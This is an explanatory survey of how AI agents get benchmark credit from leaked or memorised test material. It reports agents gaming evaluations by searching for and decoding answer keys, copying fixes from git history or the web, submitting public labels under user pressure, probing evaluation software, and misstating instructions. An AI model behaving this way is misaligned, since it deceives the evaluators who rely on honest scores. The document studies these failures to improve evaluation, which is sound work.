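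Agents often find the wording before they find the answer. Wang and colleagues compared, turn by turn, the agent's chance of reaching an explicit answer with and without an earlier context leak. On four of the five benchmarks they analysed, the chance was between 2.5 and 6.7 times as high after a leak. The fifth, a set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, had too few leaks to tell.

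One explanation is that the agent learns from the first page where to look next. Another is that some questions appear on many web pages, so an agent that finds a copy without an answer is likely to find another copy with one. Both could be true, and the turn-by-turn comparison cannot distinguish between them.

### When an explicit answer replaces reasoning

When a page contains an explicit answer, the agent only has to recognise the question it was asked and copy the answer next to it.

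Wang and colleagues give the example of a run of Tongyi DeepResearch on MedQA, which uses questions from the US medical licensing exam. The agent began by reasoning about the case and searching for relevant information. It then opened a page on Chegg, a paid homework-help website, that contained the question and its correct answer. The agent dropped its earlier line of reasoning and went straight to the leaked answer. Its final answer was correct, but the run gives little evidence about whether it could have made the diagnosis without the leak.

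Copying from such a page is harder when the benchmark lists the answer options in a different order. Suppose a study site gives the answer as "B, iron deficiency", but iron deficiency is option D in the benchmark. An agent must then copy the words rather than the letter to answer correctly. If the page gives the answer only as a letter, the agent cannot tell which answer it refers to unless the page also lists the options.

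Shuffled options often delay the copying without preventing it. Wang and colleagues report that shuffled options could mislead the agent at first, but that it might notice the mismatch after another turn or two and correct itself, as it did in the Chegg run. Their results on MedMCQA fit this account. The agent's provisional answer was correct 19% of the time on the turn when it found an explicit answer and 79% of the time one turn later, and it ended up correct on about 95% of the questions with such a leak. However, they counted every turn without a provisional answer as wrong, so some of the delay may only mean that the agent had not yet given an answer.

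An agent may also abandon its own answer for one it finds online. Han and colleagues show this in a run of Sonar Deep Research, Perplexity's web-research agent, on Humanity's Last Exam. The agent calculated a wrong answer, then found a copy of the exam that another user had uploaded to Hugging Face without access restrictions. In its reasoning, it compared its result with the dataset's label and chose the label. In other runs, agents also acknowledged in their reasoning that they had found the dataset's answer.

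This behaviour would often be sensible outside a test, because a person who asks a research agent for a fact usually wants it to trust a reliable source over its own doubtful arithmetic. Here, it earned the agent a point despite a failed calculation. A single run cannot prove that the label caused the change, but when Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and repeated the questions on which it had appeared, accuracy on those questions fell.

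A leaked answer matters less where the agent already knows the material. On GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, agents overall did no better on questions for which they retrieved a Hugging Face copy than on the rest. Their GPQA scores also barely changed when Han and colleagues turned off web search, so the agents evidently didn't need it for most of the questions they answered correctly. GPQA is also multiple-choice, and shuffled options may have kept agents from copying some of the leaked answers, though Han and colleagues did not test this. Blocking Hugging Face did lower Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on the affected questions, an effect that was not visible in the overall comparison.

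### Stumbling on a leak and looking for one

The Tongyi agent came across its Chegg page during a medical search, while Claude Opus 4.6 set out to find BrowseComp's answers. Shao and colleagues capture this difference by rating the agent's engagement with a leak on a four-point scale.

| Engagement | What the agent did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Did not use the leak | An agent ignores a search result that names the benchmark |
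| Passive | Received the information without pursuing it, and it influenced the result | The medical agent finds the answer on a study site |
| Active | Deliberately opened or used the shortcut | An agent looks up an AssistantBench answer on Hugging Face |
| Engineered | Built something to exploit the leak | The BrowseComp team writes a program to decode the answer key |

The line between passive and active is not always clear. The Sonar agent may have come across the copy of Humanity's Last Exam by accident, but it then compared two answers and chose the leaked one. Since "active" covers deliberate use as well as deliberate access, two people could reasonably classify that run differently. Intent is also hard to infer from a query. An agent that pastes a whole question into a search engine may be looking for the test, or it may just not have reworded the question.

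Shao and colleagues judge separately whether the score is misleading, because engagement does not determine this. An agent that finds a label by accident and copies it gets the same point as one that searched for it for hours. Conversely, in the 16 failed attempts on BrowseComp, the agent searched deliberately but obtained no decoded answers, so the search could not raise its score.

The two behaviours may still affect different questions. An agent can stumble on a leak while working on any question, including an easy one that it would have answered correctly anyway. An agent that searches for the benchmark as a last resort does so on questions it has failed to answer by other means, where a leaked answer is more likely to change the result. Deliberate searching should therefore inflate a score more than the same number of accidental leaks. The BrowseComp results cannot test this, because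 Anthropic reports how many of the eleven answers remained correct without the leaks but does not separate the two decoded answers from the other nine.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic did not classify the behaviour as a security problem, because it had placed no restrictions on the model's searches. Anthropic did say that the case raises concerns about how far a model might go to complete a long and expensive task. If the harness blocks a leaked page, an agent that would only have stumbled on it carries on with its research, while one that is looking for the answers may try another copy, as the BrowseComp team did when it could not read the first file.

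## Solutions within reach in coding and security tests

Unlike a web-research agent, which has to find leaked test material online, a programming or security agent may start with it in its working environment. That environment contains a copy of the project the agent must repair or the system it must attack, along with anything the evaluators forgot to remove.

### The three levels in a working environment

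In these tests, Wang and colleagues' severity levels correspond to the following material.

| Level | Programming test | Security test |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | The project's name, or the number of the problem report (the "issue") | The name of the challenge or of the competition it came from |
| Question context | The developers' discussion of the bug, or later changes to its tests | A discussion of the target that gives neither the method nor the flag |
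| Explicit answer | The accepted fix, as a commit or inside a newer release | The flag, or a write-up that contains it |

Metadata is more useful to an agent here than in web search because an issue number works as an exact search key. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can diagnose bugs in distributed systems (programs that run across several computers). In early runs, the name of the agent's working folder included the original issue number. An agent could search the project's history for that number, such as "2845", and find the commit that fixed the bug. GPT-5.4's records contained such an identifier in 102 of 360 attempts. After the designers removed the later commits and renamed the folders, the number fell to 4. These figures only count attempts in which the identifier appeared, not those in which the agent copied a fix.

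Task descriptions sometimes reveal where to find the solution. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), which compares agent harnesses on programming tasks, describes task texts that contained pull request numbers, which agents could use to find the fix in the project's history. Even a carefully edited task reveals which project it concerns, because the agent has the code.

The difference between question context and an explicit answer can be small. A comment that names the faulty function is question context, but one that includes a working repair is an explicit answer. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) identified 37 items in SWE-bench Verified where the problem report or the discussion on GitHub contained the solution. When the solution is in the report, every agent receives it as part of the task, so the item itself is faulty. Only agents that look for the discussion will find a solution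 there.

### Why the solutions are public

Benchmarks built from past bugs, such as SWE-bench, have public solutions because they include only bugs that someone has already fixed in public. Security benchmarks have a similar problem. Cybench takes its challenges from past hacking competitions, and competitors and organisers often publish write-ups afterwards.

Choosing newer or harder bugs does not put the solutions out of reach. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) presented its longer programming tasks as "contamination-resistant", with code that models had not yet seen, but the fixes were already in the projects' public repositories. The protection against training-time contamination also expires. The fixes were older than the later generation of models tested in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026).

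Original tasks are less exposed, though agents can sometimes find solutions to them too. The designers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not derive its command-line tasks from public repositories. In one task, an agent must work out the moves in a text adventure game from a video of someone playing it at speed. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) describes a run in which GPT-5.4 instead searched a speedrunning website for the list of moves.

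Adams and colleagues, who evaluate models at the AI company Poolside, were less sure about another run. The agent had to reproduce a program that draws images by tracing rays of light. It found a small published program that solved a similar problem and took ideas from it without copying it. Engineers routinely do this, and Adams and colleagues decline to dismiss it as cheating.

### Routes to the solution

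An agent can find the solution most easily in the project's own version history. Most projects use Git, a program that stores every commit in a hidden folder next to the code. To prepare a test item, evaluators return the visible files to their state before the fix. Unless they also delete the later commits, the fix stays in the hidden folder, where an agent can find the right commit and copy the fix from it.

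Adams and colleagues reproduce a run in which an agent found the solution in three commands. The task was to change a function in Ansible, a tool for managing servers. The agent searched the full commit history for the function's name, found a recent commit that fixed it, and displayed the whole change. Looking through old commits is a normal way to understand unfamiliar code, so an agent may well begin such a search without thinking about a benchmark.

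Evaluators can easily miss some solutions when they clean a repository's commit history. In SWE-bench Multilingual, the preparation software removed later commits from Python projects but not from projects in other languages, according to *Claw-SWE-Bench*. For those, it only removed the link to the online copy, so the later commits stayed in the local history. Evaluators may also keep using old copies of a benchmark after its maintainers have fixed such a fault. Published scores on the same benchmark can therefore come from different environments, some containing the solutions and some not.

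Even with the history gone, an agent with internet access can download the project again from GitHub or install a newer release that already contains the fix. When Adams and colleagues blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives, another code-hosting site and package registries, which programmers use to install software. Not all of these attempts worked. Registries are hard to block because many tasks depend on them.

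Ordinary files in the environment can also reveal that a problem has already been solved. One SWE-bench Multilingual item concerns a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line tool for processing data. The copy of jq installed in the environment was newer than the fix. The agent tried to reproduce the bug, failed, concluded that someone had already fixed it, and began to look for the fix. Jain uses this case in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* to show how an agent can infer that it is working on an old, solved problem. The installed program revealed only that a solution existed, so its effect was closest to that of metadata.

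Sometimes the evaluators' own software or instructions reveal the answer to the model. Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 public items of SWE-Bench Pro and classified 22 as defective mainly because the instructions revealed details of the solution or the tests. In one item, the instructions specified which block of code to change in which function to handle a decryption error. The corrected version describes only how the program should behave when decryption fails. What counts as leakage is a matter of judgement here too. Engineers rejected 26 of the leakage warnings from automated reviewers.

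When task instructions leak the solution, searching an agent's trajectory for suspicious actions would not reveal the problem, because following instructions is normal behavior. The leak makes absolute scores too high, but because it reaches every system tested, it is less likely to distort a ranking than a leak that only some agents look for.

### The US review of past runs

In late 2025, CAISI searched the logs of evaluations it had run for other purposes. A language model flagged possible cheating, and people checked each successful case. On Cybench, the review covered 40 challenges and 11 models, with some models attempting each challenge several times. GPT-5 solved three challenges by finding flags or walkthroughs online, and o3 solved one. Hamin and Edelman put these cases at 0.3% of the logs.

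The SWE-bench Verified review covered five models, each run once on 498 items. Only o3 solved items by looking up newer code, which it did in two runs. That is 0.08% of all 2,490 runs, which CAISI rounds to 0.1%, and 0.4% of o3's runs.

CAISI calls both percentages lower bounds because its tool may have missed cases. The percentages also include only successful attempts. NIST reports that attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common, although many of these, such as guessing flags, did not involve leaked solutions.

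The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted cheating attempts in its own security tests and found much higher numbers. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat at least sometimes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's definition of cheating covers searching the internet for solutions, but also attacking systems outside the task and probing the evaluation software, so only some of these were attempts at contamination. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and it knows of no successful cheating in the results it has reported.

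### Scores with and without the routes

An evaluator can estimate the inflation from these leaks by removing the routes and running the test again.

In 2026, Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, used a stricter harness that replaced each project's history with a single commit and blocked internet access except to approved package registries.

| System | Standard harness, SWE-Bench Pro | Stricter harness | Difference |
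|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | | | Under 1 point |
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

Cursor has a commercial interest in how coding models compare because it makes one, Composer. Jain also promotes CursorBench, the company's benchmark built from non-public code. But Composer had the largest drop, which is an awkward result for Cursor to publish. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer ranked ninth of 18 model configurations in the standard harness and last in the stricter one.

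Cursor also had a language model examine 731 Opus 4.8 Max trajectories from SWE-Bench Pro without telling it which runs had passed. In 57% of them, the agent had found the merged fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the project's history. Of the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix.

That last figure is probably larger than the share of the score that depended on retrieved fixes. A score of 87.1% means about 637 solved items, so about 400 of them involved a retrieved fix. The stricter harness lowered the score by the equivalent of only 103 items, so if nothing else had changed, Opus 4.8 would have solved roughly three quarters of the 400 without the fix. Dan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model copied fixes from GitHub on 351 solved items and still solved 237 of them once they blocked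 the site.

Cursor's differences only approximate the inflation. An agent could still have downloaded a newer release from an approved registry, in which case the true effect would be larger than measured. The stricter harness also blocked online documentation and removed the history from before the bug, which a programmer could properly use, so the measured effect could be too large. Jain notes that the gaps depended on the prompt, and that agents tried to retrieve solutions more often when told to work without stopping.

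In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) from Amazon's cloud division isolated one route to the solutions, the repository's later commits. They turned off internet access and ran models on SWE-Bench Pro with and without those commits. They kept everything up to the start of the task, including the earlier history, the same.

| Model | With later commits | Without them | Difference | Items solved after opening the exact fix |
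|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 43.39% | 14.36 points | |
| Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 points | 4.67% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 3.66 points | 4.32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.32 points | 5.33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | −0.50 points | 0.21% |

Most of the other models changed by about a point or less, which could be chance. Qwen3-Coder Next's clean score is close to the 44.3% its developer published. Someone who tested it only in the leaky environment would have concluded that a better harness had added 13 points.

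The last column counts only solved runs in which the agent displayed the exact commit with the accepted fix. Gupta and colleagues call it a lower bound on exposure, since an agent can also find the fix in a later release or a neighbouring commit. Such cases may explain why Opus 4.6 lost more points than one would expect from the column. GPT-5.4 lost fewer than expected, presumably because it could have solved some of those items without seeing the fix.

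The effects were much larger in the same environment when Gupta and colleagues told the agent to consult the project's history before editing any file. Qwen3.6 27B scored 51.40% with the normal prompt and 66.81% with the added instruction. Without the later commits, it scored 49.68%. The instruction did not mention a solution and would be reasonable advice for debugging.

For Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, Cursor measured a difference of under 1 point after closing both routes, whereas Gupta and colleagues measured almost 7 points after closing only one. The second difference is too large to be chance, and the trajectories confirm that the model opened fixes. The two teams used different harnesses and prompts, which could have affected how likely the agent was to look through the history, but nobody has tested this directly.

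*Claw-SWE-Bench* adds a third comparison, with eight models on the 300 items of SWE-bench Multilingual. No model scored higher after later commits were removed. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be noise.

### Labels in the workspace

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, studied what agents do when the answers are openly available and a user keeps asking for a higher score. In their benchmark, AgentPressureBench, an agent builds a machine-learning model, for example to classify types of forest. The agent's workspace contains training data and a public evaluation file with labels, while a private evaluation file stays hidden. After each of up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reports the public score and demands an improvement.

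Thirteen agents attempted 34 tasks three times each, for 1,326 runs. In 403 of them (30%), the agent exploited the public labels at least once. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but its abstract and results give 403.) GPT-5.4 did so in 97.1% of its runs, while Llama 3.3 70B never did. A language model judged whether each run contained an exploit. When compared with human reviewers, it missed 15 cases and wrongly flagged 2, so the true number may be higher.

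Some agents submitted the labels as their predictions. Others used them as extra training data, which is harder to notice because the result still looks like the output of a trained model. GPT models mostly submitted the labels, while Claude models mostly trained on them.

Comparing scores on the public and private files reveals the inflation. In a smaller preliminary study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each made five attempts to predict a yes-or-no outcome from census data. All ten runs reached 100% accuracy on the public file, but accuracy on the private file stayed near 81%. In a task on locating characters in Japanese documents, Opus 4.6 copied the public labels and scored 1.00 on the public data and 0.00 on the private data.

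The user's tone affected how soon agents exploited the labels. Chen and colleagues ran four agents on three tasks at each level of pressure. By the fifth round, agents had exploited the labels in 25% of runs with mild encouragement and 75% with insistent demands. With abusive messages, the rate was 41.7%. There were only 12 runs per level, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

Instructions had a clearer effect. Under the default prompt, all 12 runs exploited the labels. When the prompt described the labels as part of a held-out test, 9 did. When it explicitly forbade using them for training or prediction, only 1 did. One agent that received the milder wording decided not to train on the labels but then copied them into its submission.

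Chen and colleagues deliberately put the labels in the workspace, so their 30% measures how often these agents used available answers under pressure, not how often benchmarks leave answers accessible. Whether an agent did anything wrong is debatable when the user asked for a higher public score and set no rule against using the labels, but the public score is misleading either way.

### Rates below 1% and gaps above 10 points

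CAISI's 0.1% and Cursor's 14.1 points can both be right, because they measure different things in different systems.

| Source | What was tested | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Five models on SWE-bench Verified, with internet access | Runs that succeeded by looking up newer code | 0.1% |
| *DistDebug-Bench* | GPT-5.4, with later commits available | Attempts in which the hidden issue number appeared | 28.3% |
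| Jain | Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro, with web and history | Successful runs that retrieved the fix | 63% |
| Jain | The same | Score lost in the stricter harness | 14.1 points |
| Gupta and colleagues | Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, without internet | Score lost without later commits | 6.9 points |
| Chen and colleagues | 13 agents with labels in the workspace | Runs that exploited the labels | 30.4% |

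Part of the difference comes from how the figures were calculated. CAISI pooled five models, four of which had no successful cases, while Cursor's figure describes one model that used leaks heavily. CAISI also counted cases its reviewers had confirmed, while a difference in scores includes the effect of leaks that nobody noticed.

The models matter more. CAISI's logs date from 2025 or earlier and include no model newer than GPT-5. Cursor tested three versions of Claude Opus on SWE-bench Multilingual with the same two harnesses and the highest effort setting. The gap in scores between the harnesses was 0.3 points for Opus 4.6, 4.3 for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 for Opus 4.8. At a comparable setting, the gap did not grow from GPT-5.4 (3.8 points) to GPT-5.5 (3.4 points). AISI also found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

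Training may explain why models differ so much. Poolside was training a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful results, when its SWE-Bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%. Adams and colleagues became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks didn't jump, and they traced the increase to solutions in the version history. If a training environment rewards any code that passes the tests, a model can learn to look for the fix first.

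CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* notes that CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators had not. CAISI learned this from their published transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation set no clear standard. Internet access was evidently not enough to produce a high rate of cheating with the models of that time.

Access to leaked solutions can leave a score almost unchanged. Dan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on their corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro with internet access, and it contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs (5.0%). In 25 of those, it downloaded the project it was supposed to repair. Without internet access, it still solved 99.4% of the items, so downloading fixes could have raised its score by at most 0.6 percentage points.

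## Test material already in the trained model

An agent with no internet access and a clean workspace can still use whatever its model learned in training. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, tries to block every way of finding the answer during a run. The agent gets documentation and a compiled program that it can run but not read, and must write new code that behaves the same way. The agent has no access to the source code, version history or internet. But the programs are open-source projects, such as the database SQLite. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which introduces a revised version of the test, notes that some of this code may have been in large models' training data.

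Run-time controls cannot remove this kind of contamination because they only limit what enters the agent's record during the test. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, and an evaluator cannot remove a single benchmark from them. An agent that remembers a fix does not need to search for it or open a file. The remaining options are to use newly written items or to find out what the model remembers.

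A model may also have seen the material without being able to recall it. Vetto compares this to the "reversal curse", where a model that learned "A is B" often cannot produce "B is A". Similarly, a model that has read SQLite's code may be unable to reconstruct it from the program's behaviour. A public solution therefore shows only that contamination is possible, and a claim of contamination needs evidence that the model can use what it saw.

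### How much a model can recall

Leaks through training vary in severity too, as the Django username bug shows.

| What the model recalls | Example |
|---|---|
| The benchmark | It recognises the task's ID as belonging to SWE-bench |
| The question | It can write out the bug report |
| The question and answer | It can write out the repair, `\Z` in place of `$` |
| The hidden tests | It knows which usernames the tests will try |

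The first three rows correspond to Wang and colleagues' levels for web search. Recall of hidden tests matters most when the tests require something the task description leaves out. A model that remembers such tests can pass them, even though an able programmer who follows the description would fail.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One was a Django task whose tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2 (it was 4.1). The model could have learned this from Django's public release notes without seeing the benchmark, but a programmer facing the original problem could not have looked it up because version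 4.1 had not been released yet.

For a broader check, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 received each task's ID, description, reference solution and tests. It then had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of the task, and could change its prompts or supply the first words of the model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information had appeared, from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much about the task itself, and people then reviewed them.

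All three models reproduced some of the material, but the published examples are not equally convincing.

The clearest example is Gemini 3 Flash's response to the username bug task. When GPT-5 gave it only the task's ID, Gemini produced details of the bug report and the fix, including the correct line numbers.

GPT-5.2 received an ID and part of a sentence about a login function that should not query the database when the username is missing. It produced the condition that Django's developers had added, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention. However, it put the condition in the wrong place, although OpenAI describes the result as the exact reference solution. Django's function checks for a missing username only after looking for it under an alternative name, such as an email address. The recalled version checks first, so it could reject valid logins on some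 websites.

Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code that the fix deleted from Astropy, an astronomy library. Any copy of Astropy from before the fix contains those lines, including the one an agent gets to work on. The quotation therefore shows that Opus had memorised part of the library and could connect it to the task, but it is weaker evidence that Opus had seen the solution.

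The audit shows that training exposed all three models to some of the material. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that each model could recall, so the audit does not show how many points this exposure added to their scores.

OpenAI stopped using the benchmark because many of its tests were also faulty. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name that was not in the description. In another 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the description.

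About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Further gains would increasingly have to come from tasks where remembering an unstated detail helps more than programming skill. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it in training, and asked other developers to stop reporting the score too.

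OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where the same kind of probing had found fewer and milder cases and no model had reproduced a complete fix. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew this recommendation five months later, in July 2026, after finding that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Memorisation also remained a problem. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 and Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, both companies attached notes about it to their SWE-Bench Pro scores.

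OpenAI reported that scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better programming, recall from training and fixes copied during the test could all have played a part, but the scores alone cannot show how much each contributed.

### Base models that recite test sets

A base model is a language model that has been trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions or act as an agent. Researchers usually test one by showing it a few solved examples and then a new question. The testing software stops the output once the model has answered.

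Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, let the models keep writing and compared the extra text with the benchmark's test items that were not already in the prompt. This avoids a weakness of OpenAI's method, in which the questioner knows the solution and might give some of it away.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, for example, answered a question from OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, then wrote out other test questions with their options and correct answers, in the same order as the test set. Of the next 15 questions, 14 matched completely. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, it reproduced a misspelling, "examble". A model might produce one similar question by chance, but it is unlikely to produce a whole series in the right order. The order also suggests that the training data included the dataset itself, or a copy of it, and not just scattered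 questions from websites.

Qin and colleagues counted a leak only when a single generated item contained the complete question, any options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. For a programming problem, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program did not count.

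The researchers tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks. The table gives the share of leaked items for six of the benchmarks and the average scores on all 20.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
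| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with zero credit for leaked items | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

The strict rule can miss almost all of a leak. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval with more tests, and its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but it reproduced both the question and the HumanEval+ solution for only 6.1%. The strict count is therefore low, even though the model could recite a solution to almost every problem.

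The rule can also flag leaks that did not happen. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, Sarah is a better surgeon than Maria, so one of them always got the easier cases in the first sentence and the harder cases in the second. A model that sees the first sentence can write the second without having seen it. The rule flagged between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande as leaked in each of the four models, and Qin and colleagues warn against reading this as contamination. A result of zero does not rule out contamination, because the probe may have missed it.

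The last row of the table shows what Qin and colleagues call the Anti-Hack score, which counts every leaked item as wrong and keeps the total number of items the same. On this score, ERNIE falls from first place to last. The score still counts the WinoGrande matches as leaked, and they account for about a third of the small losses of DeepSeek and Hy3 but very little of ERNIE's loss.

Giving zero credit for leaked items is one possible correction, and a harsh one, because it assumes that the model could not have solved any of them by itself. ERNIE's fall to last place depends heavily on this assumption. About three quarters of its loss comes from three benchmarks: HumanEval, OpenBookQA and GSM8K. ERNIE could recite at least a quarter of the questions on seven benchmarks. On the other 13, its reported scores average 84.3, compared with 80.0 to 81.2 for the other three models, though undetected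 leaks may have raised its scores there too. ERNIE's scores on the seven leaked benchmarks are poor evidence of its ability, but the study does not show that it is the weakest of the four models.

These benchmarks consist of questions and short programs, not agent tasks. They matter for agents because developers build agents on public base models, and an agent inherits any test material its base model has memorized.

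### Hidden tests in an agent's reasoning

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, sometimes follows rules that are not in its task. Schaeffer and Räuker of R40 Research reported that in 23.3% of its attempts at version 4.0 of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, the model stated grading rules that existed only in the hidden tests, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did so.

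Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with one attempt per task. They used a language model to look for rules that the agent could not have read in its instructions or tool output. The language model found at least one such rule on 9 of 63 tasks for K3.1 Pro (14.3%) and on 1 of 63 for K3 (1.6%). When the researchers instead asked the two agent models to list the instructions they had received, the counts were 34 of 66 for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3.

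In one run, the task was to calculate the radioactivity of a food sample. K3.1 Pro considered an additional correction and had a physical reason for making it, but left it out on the grounds that the instructions prohibited it. The task contained no such prohibition, yet the value calculated without the correction fell within the range that the hidden test accepts.

The difference between the two models probably arose late in training. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) adds that it received much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. Nobody has shown how the model learned the rules. The test files may have been in the training data. The model might also have practised on the same tasks and learned from success and failure what the tests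 accept, without reading the test files.

An automatic judge produced these counts, and Qin and colleagues do not report how often it was wrong. They call the rules "candidates", and some could be good guesses. In their main example, the task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. But music textbooks give conventional ranges for the four voices, so a model could supply plausible ones without having seen the test. Asking for a list of instructions also encourages a model to fill in what such a task would normally require.

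The same judge assessed both models on the same tasks, so its errors do not easily explain the gap between them. If the models were equally prone to such statements, a gap as wide as 9 to 1 would occur by chance at most about 2% of the time. The judge could still flag one model more often for other reasons if, for instance, K3.1 Pro describes its reasoning in more detail and so gives the judge more to flag.

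Another of Schaeffer and Räuker's tests provides better evidence. They edited a task file so that it contradicted one of the hidden rules, and K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule. An agent that had inferred the rule from the task should have stopped applying it after the edit. The counts are best read as a rough measure of how often this happens, and do not show how much of K3.1 Pro's benchmark score depends on it.

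### Familiar tasks with small changes

Another way to look for memorisation is to change a familiar task slightly and see whether the agent can still do it. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo did this in MaxxBench, which alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the programming benchmark DeepSWE. One change requires lowercase filenames. The reference solutions and tests change accordingly.

Qin and colleagues tested two models on both versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The researchers interpret these drops as a sign of overfitting, meaning the models have adapted to these particular tasks and not to programming in general.

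*DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents* reports that DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch, with no solutions taken from old public repositories, so that no model could have seen the solutions in training. As with SWE-Bench Pro, this protection expires once newer models can train on the tasks or on imitations of them.

The altered tasks may also simply be harder, since even an easy new requirement gives an agent another way to fail. Kimi kept 81% of its original score and DeepSeek kept 82%. One would expect such similar shares if the changes made any agent fail on about a fifth of the tasks it could otherwise solve, whether or not it had seen the originals.

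If the score of a model trained before DeepSWE was published fell just as much, that would mean the altered tasks are harder for every model. Among the failed attempts, an agent that reads the instruction about lowercase filenames and then uses the original names is probably following a habit, while one that gets the names right and breaks something else may have found the task difficult. Without such checks, the drop of 15.8 points is only an upper limit on what familiarity contributed to the gap, and the actual contribution could be far smaller.

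### Near-duplicates and familiar patterns

A model can also benefit from training examples that share almost no text with the test. One problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, for instance turning `[1, [2, 3]]` into `[1, 2, 3]`. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) found another program that does this in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish their data. The benchmark's solution keeps a list of the parts it has yet to process, while the training example calls itself on each inner list and uses different names. A model that learns the training example can still solve the benchmark problem.

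Spiesberger and colleagues call such a pair semantic duplicates, meaning that learning to solve the training example is enough to solve the test item. Developers usually remove test material from training data by searching for identical passages, such as 13 consecutive words or 50 consecutive characters. The two list-flattening programs may share no such passage. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied published filters to the duplicates they had found, no single method removed more than 6.5% of them. Qin and colleagues' probe would also miss this kind of contamination because it accepts only exact matches.

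To find duplicates by meaning, Spiesberger and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared every test item *a* with every training example *b* by cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

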